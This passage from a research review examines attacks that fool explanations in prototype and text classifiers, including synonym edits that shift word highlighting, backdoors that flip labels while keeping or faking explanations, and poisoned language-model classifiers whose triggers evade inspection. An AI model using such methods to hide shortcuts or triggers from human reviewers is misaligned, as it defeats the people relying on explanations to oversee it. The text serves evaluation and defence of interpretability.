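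Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies: training the encoder on attacked inputs, and limiting how much its output can change when the input changes slightly.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* tests the first remedy on a prototype network for sound. The attack alters a recording to push its embedding towards a randomly chosen prototype. Under the strongest attack, training against attacks on the predictions raised the embedding stability score from 0.71 to 0.92 and the prediction score from 0.07 to 0.43. Training against attacks on the embeddings is closer to what Zheng and colleagues proposed, but surprisingly it raised the scores only to 0.81 and 0.18. Neither score measures how often the displayed prototypes changed.

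Khan and colleagues tried the second remedy, a Lipschitz limit, on images, but they measured only predictions. They also note that a constant function is the most stable possible but useless, and the same applies to a display that never changes.

### Text attacks on highlighted words

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) attacks explanations that give each word an importance score. Its program, TextExplanationFooler, works much like a word-substitution attack on predictions. It masks each word in turn to find which ones affect the scores most, then tries up to 15 synonyms for each of these words and keeps the one that changes the scores most without changing the label. A substitute must be the same part of speech, and the program leaves words such as "the" alone. It needs only the classifier's outputs and explanations.

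They tested it on two sets of film reviews, Yelp reviews, AG-News articles and a collection of real and fake news. For each dataset they trained six classifiers, including BERT, and attacked three types of explanation. Two are based on gradients, which measure how sharply the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. The third uses the network's attention weights.

The main measure is the correlation between the importance scores before and after the edit, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. In a news example about Romania, the correlation fell to −0.07, while the probability of the correct topic fell only from 99 to 97 percent. In a film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" lowered the correlation to 0.18. For every dataset, classifier and explanation method, the attack lowered the correlation more than random synonyms did.

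The news example is less convincing than it looks from the number alone, because one of the edits replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which isn't a synonym. Ivankay and colleagues argue that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations. This is reasonable for a harmless edit, but Ju and colleagues showed that an edit can change which words a classifier uses without changing its prediction. Some of the new highlighting may therefore be correct.

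A later attack makes smaller edits. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, let a language model suggest words that fit the context, and they divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

$$k = \max_{x'} \frac{\text{change in the highlighting}}{\text{change in the text}} .$$

The change in the highlighting and the change in the text are both on a scale from 0 to 1 when a sentence encoder measures the text. For the sentence "press the delete key", the older attack produced "newspaper the delete key", which changed the highlighting by 0.2 and the text by about as much. The ratio of highlighting change to text change was 1.1. The new attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, produced "hit the delete key", which changed the highlighting by 0.53 and the text by slightly less than 0.02, for a ratio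 of 30.

On the same five datasets, the ratio was 30 to 50 percent higher with the new attack for most combinations of classifier and explanation. It was 50 to 150 percent higher when the change in the text was measured by how much the edit lowered the text's likelihood under a language model. Dividing by the size of the edit would also make sense for prototypes, because a display that changes after the "hit" edit is a bigger problem than one that changes after the "newspaper" edit.

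These attacks probably make a prototype display seem more fragile than it would be. A gradient measures how steep a function is, and the steepness can differ a lot between two texts even when the function's value is nearly the same. Prototype similarities, like attention weights, are values the network computes rather than gradients. Ivankay and colleagues found that attention in transformers was more robust than the other explanations they tested, which fits this reasoning. However, attention was less robust in BERT's later layers than in its earlier ones, and text prototype networks usually take their embeddings from the last layer.

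### The same attack on prototypes

To attack a prototype display, a tester can replace the correlation between word scores with the overlap between lists of prototypes. With $D_k(x)$ for the $k$ prototypes displayed for text $x$ and $\hat y(x)$ for its label, the attack looks for an edit that solves

$$\max_{x'} \left[ 1 - \frac{|D_k(x) \cap D_k(x')|}{k} \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(x') = \hat y(x) ,$$

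with the same limits on substitutes as before.

Overlap is a poor guide for the search, because most single edits leave it at 100 percent, and the program then can't tell which of them came close to changing the list. A better guide is the margin

$$M(x') = \max_{j \notin D_k(x)} s_j(x') - \min_{j \in D_k(x)} s_j(x') ,$$

which is below zero as long as every displayed prototype is more similar to the text than every hidden one. In the six-prototype example it starts at 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. A synonym that raises it to −0.04 is worth keeping, even though the list is still the same. If the display ranks prototypes by contribution, the tester uses contributions in place of similarities.

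In the second type of attack, the tester looks for the edit with the highest overlap among those that change the label. This attack would compare all the flips it can find instead of stopping at the first, so it would measure how often someone can flip the label without changing the display. That rate could be much higher than the rate among ordinary flips.

A planted cue lets the tester decide whether a changed explanation is wrong. Suppose "#1" makes the network label "The soup #1 was cold" as positive, and the display includes a prototype with "#1". Synonym attacks can change "soup" to "broth" and "cold" to "chilly", but not "#1". If deleting "#1" from the edited text still turns the label negative, the label still depends on the cue, so an edit that removed the "#1" prototype from the display has hidden the shortcut. The tester can report the hit rate before and after such an attack.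 If it falls from 75 to 20 percent, the display reveals the shortcut in ordinary texts, but an attacker can hide it by choosing words carefully.

### A new label with the old explanation

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked image prototype networks by changing the networks themselves. They used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network change its prediction whenever the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger was one of four small patches, which could appear in any corner of a medical image.

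The network was PIP-Net, trained to classify either skin lesions as benign or malignant, or bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. Baniecki and Biecek made two versions of the attack. In the disguised version, they trained the network to change its prediction for an image with the patch, but to represent that image much as the original network had represented it without the patch. In the red herring version, they dropped the second requirement, so the explanation could change too.

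They measure drift with a loss that grows as the altered network's representation of an image diverges from the original network's. The table compares images with and without the patch for three encoders on each of the two tasks.

| | Disguised | Red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by the patch | 75–91% | 78–97% |
| Increase in drift, average | 1.3-fold | 26-fold |
| Increase in drift, range | 1.1- to 1.6-fold | 4.5- to 88-fold |
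| Accuracy lost on ordinary images | 0–5 points | 0–6 points |

The patch changed about 85 percent of the predictions across both versions. The average increase of 26 depends heavily on one encoder, which had increases of 39 and 88. Increases for the other two encoders ranged from 4.5 to about 10.

The drift is small in the disguised version, but at least one prototype still has to respond differently if the label flips. In one example, the patch activated one additional prototype, which looked like a plausible reason for the new label, and nothing in the display pointed to the patch.

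A large drift doesn't help the user either. In the red herring version, the user saw new prototypes that supported the wrong label, which made a consistent but false argument. The idea comes from *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which used both kinds of attack on methods that explain a classifier's predictions after it makes them. In one case, a trigger made a classifier accept Android malware as harmless, and the explanation highlighted harmless features.

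Without such training, a backdoor may leave traces in the explanation. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) examined backdoored language models that explain their own answers, and found that the explanations were worse when the text contained the trigger.

Baniecki and Biecek's evidence is strongest for the predictions. For the displays, they mainly report examples and the drift, which they say is hard to compare between datasets and networks. A count of the displays that hid the patch would be more informative. Some attacks failed, usually for one particular patch or corner, and in those cases the display highlighted the patch as the reason.

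They also found that inspecting all the prototypes in advance can't immediately reveal the backdoor, because the images used to illustrate them don't contain the patch. Checking every prototype of a text network for odd words would fail for the same reason if the displayed texts don't contain the trigger.

### Classifying birds with car parts

In a second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT, an image network that recognizes bird species. Like many text networks, ProtoViT projects its prototypes onto training data, in this case pieces of images. Baniecki and Biecek replaced these with the pieces of other images that had the most similar embeddings. One set of replacements came from bird species the network had never seen, and the other from photographs of cars. The table shows accuracy in percent.

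| Encoder | Original prototypes | Other birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The best network lost only 1.5 points when all its prototypes were parts of cars. In one explanation, the main reason for identifying a bird as a least auklet was that its eye resembled a headlight (similarity 3.23 out of 4).

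Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are not interpretable by design, but the experiment shows only that a network can be accurate with prototypes that make no sense to people. Accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes make sense. The experiment doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were misleading. A user would notice the car prototypes at once, but prototypes from other bird species are a more realistic concern, because they look right and reduce accuracy only slightly.

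A tester could try the same on text by projecting the prototypes of a network trained on restaurant reviews onto film reviews. The prototype "The food was awful" might become "The film was awful". If accuracy stayed the same, the network would seem to respond to tone rather than to anything about restaurants. The original prototypes would not have revealed this.

Whole-text networks may tolerate such replacements less well than ProtoViT did. Its DeiT-Small version had 2,000 prototypes, each a small part of an image, and car photographs contain a huge number of parts to choose from. Replacing ten whole-text prototypes requires ten complete reviews with suitable embeddings. Even projecting Proto-Trex's prototypes onto its own training texts lowered its accuracy. Networks that compare spans should be easier to manipulate, because a phrase such as "I would not recommend it" can occur in a review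 of almost anything.

### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a word or character completely. This rules out Zheng and colleagues' attack in its original form, but it's a weak defence. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) describes a fluent film-review sentence, produced by changing words, whose embedding was closer to that of a chosen text than any training example's was. So word changes can move an embedding fairly precisely, at least in an ordinary classifier.

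Whole-text prototypes make a trigger easier to hide in one respect, because displaying whole reviews doesn't mark any part of the input. PIP-Net marks the part of the image that matched each prototype, so a disguised attack has to keep those marks away from the trigger patch. ProtoLens would mark a span of the text, which might contain the trigger.

However, text networks often have few prototypes, which makes a change harder to hide. In the six-prototype example, suppose a disguised attack must keep the three displayed similarities at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and every hidden similarity at or below 0.60. The two hidden complaints can then lower the score gap by at most 1.80 in total, while the displayed prototypes contribute 1.70. The label flips only if the similarity to the hidden favourable review also falls from 0.50 to below 0.10. The attack can therefore succeed only if the encoder can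 produce this combination of similarities. Such an attack would be much easier with hundreds of hidden prototypes.

Projection can help or hurt, depending on the candidate texts. If they include training texts with the trigger, a prototype may be projected onto one of them and show the user the trigger. Projecting onto a clean set of texts can't reveal the trigger this way.

A reader is more likely to notice an odd phrase in a review than to understand a patch in the corner of an X-ray, which could be a label or a flaw in the image. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) asked people to identify film-review sentences that contained triggers. Participants missed 22 percent of the sentences with an inserted phrase, such as "I watch this 3D movie", but 64 percent of those with a subtle change of style. Readers can therefore catch many crude triggers without prototypes,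 so a prototype display would be most useful for detecting changes in style.

### Shortcuts without an attacker

Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker who has full access to the network and its training data. One objection is that few attackers have that access. Someone who wants a restaurant review classified as positive can usually only edit the review.

Some of the attacks need much less access to the model. TextExplanationFooler uses only outputs and explanations, and its edits also worked to some extent on classifiers and explanation methods other than those it chose them for. When these transferred edits replaced about a tenth of the words, they lowered the correlation by up to 0.4 more than random synonyms did. Ivankay and colleagues also compiled fixed lists of replacements, such as "decent" for "good", that change the highlighting without any queries to the classifier. *Black-Box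 Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found that the predictions of an image prototype network trained on ballots were as vulnerable as those of ordinary networks to attackers without access to the parameters, but it didn't measure the effect on explanations.

The company that builds a network has full access to it. If it has to justify its decisions to customers or a regulator, the company may have a reason to prefer explanations that look good.

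More importantly, a trigger can arise without an attacker. Baniecki and Biecek note that medical images already contain features that happen to occur with a diagnosis without causing it, and that networks learn to use them. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) similarly treat backdoors in text classifiers as misleading correlations between simple features and labels. In the restaurant chain example, "airport" works like a trigger for the negative label, although nobody put it there on purpose.

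These results may not apply to natural shortcuts. He et al. could filter out inserted triggers almost perfectly because the triggers correlated with the label much more strongly than ordinary words did. The link between "airport" and complaints might not stand out as clearly. The 1.3-fold drift is also not a good estimate for natural shortcuts, because nobody trains a restaurant network to keep its explanation the same when a review mentions the airport.

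The red herring version is closer to a natural shortcut, because neither one's training requires the explanation to stay the same. If a natural shortcut behaves similarly, adding "at the airport" to a happy review will flip the label and change the display, probably to ordinary complaints about cold food. The user will see a negative label with negative prototypes and have little reason to suspect the phrase. To check this, a tester can add the phrase to 100 happy reviews, keep those whose label flips, and count how many of the new displays contain a prototype that mentions an airport.
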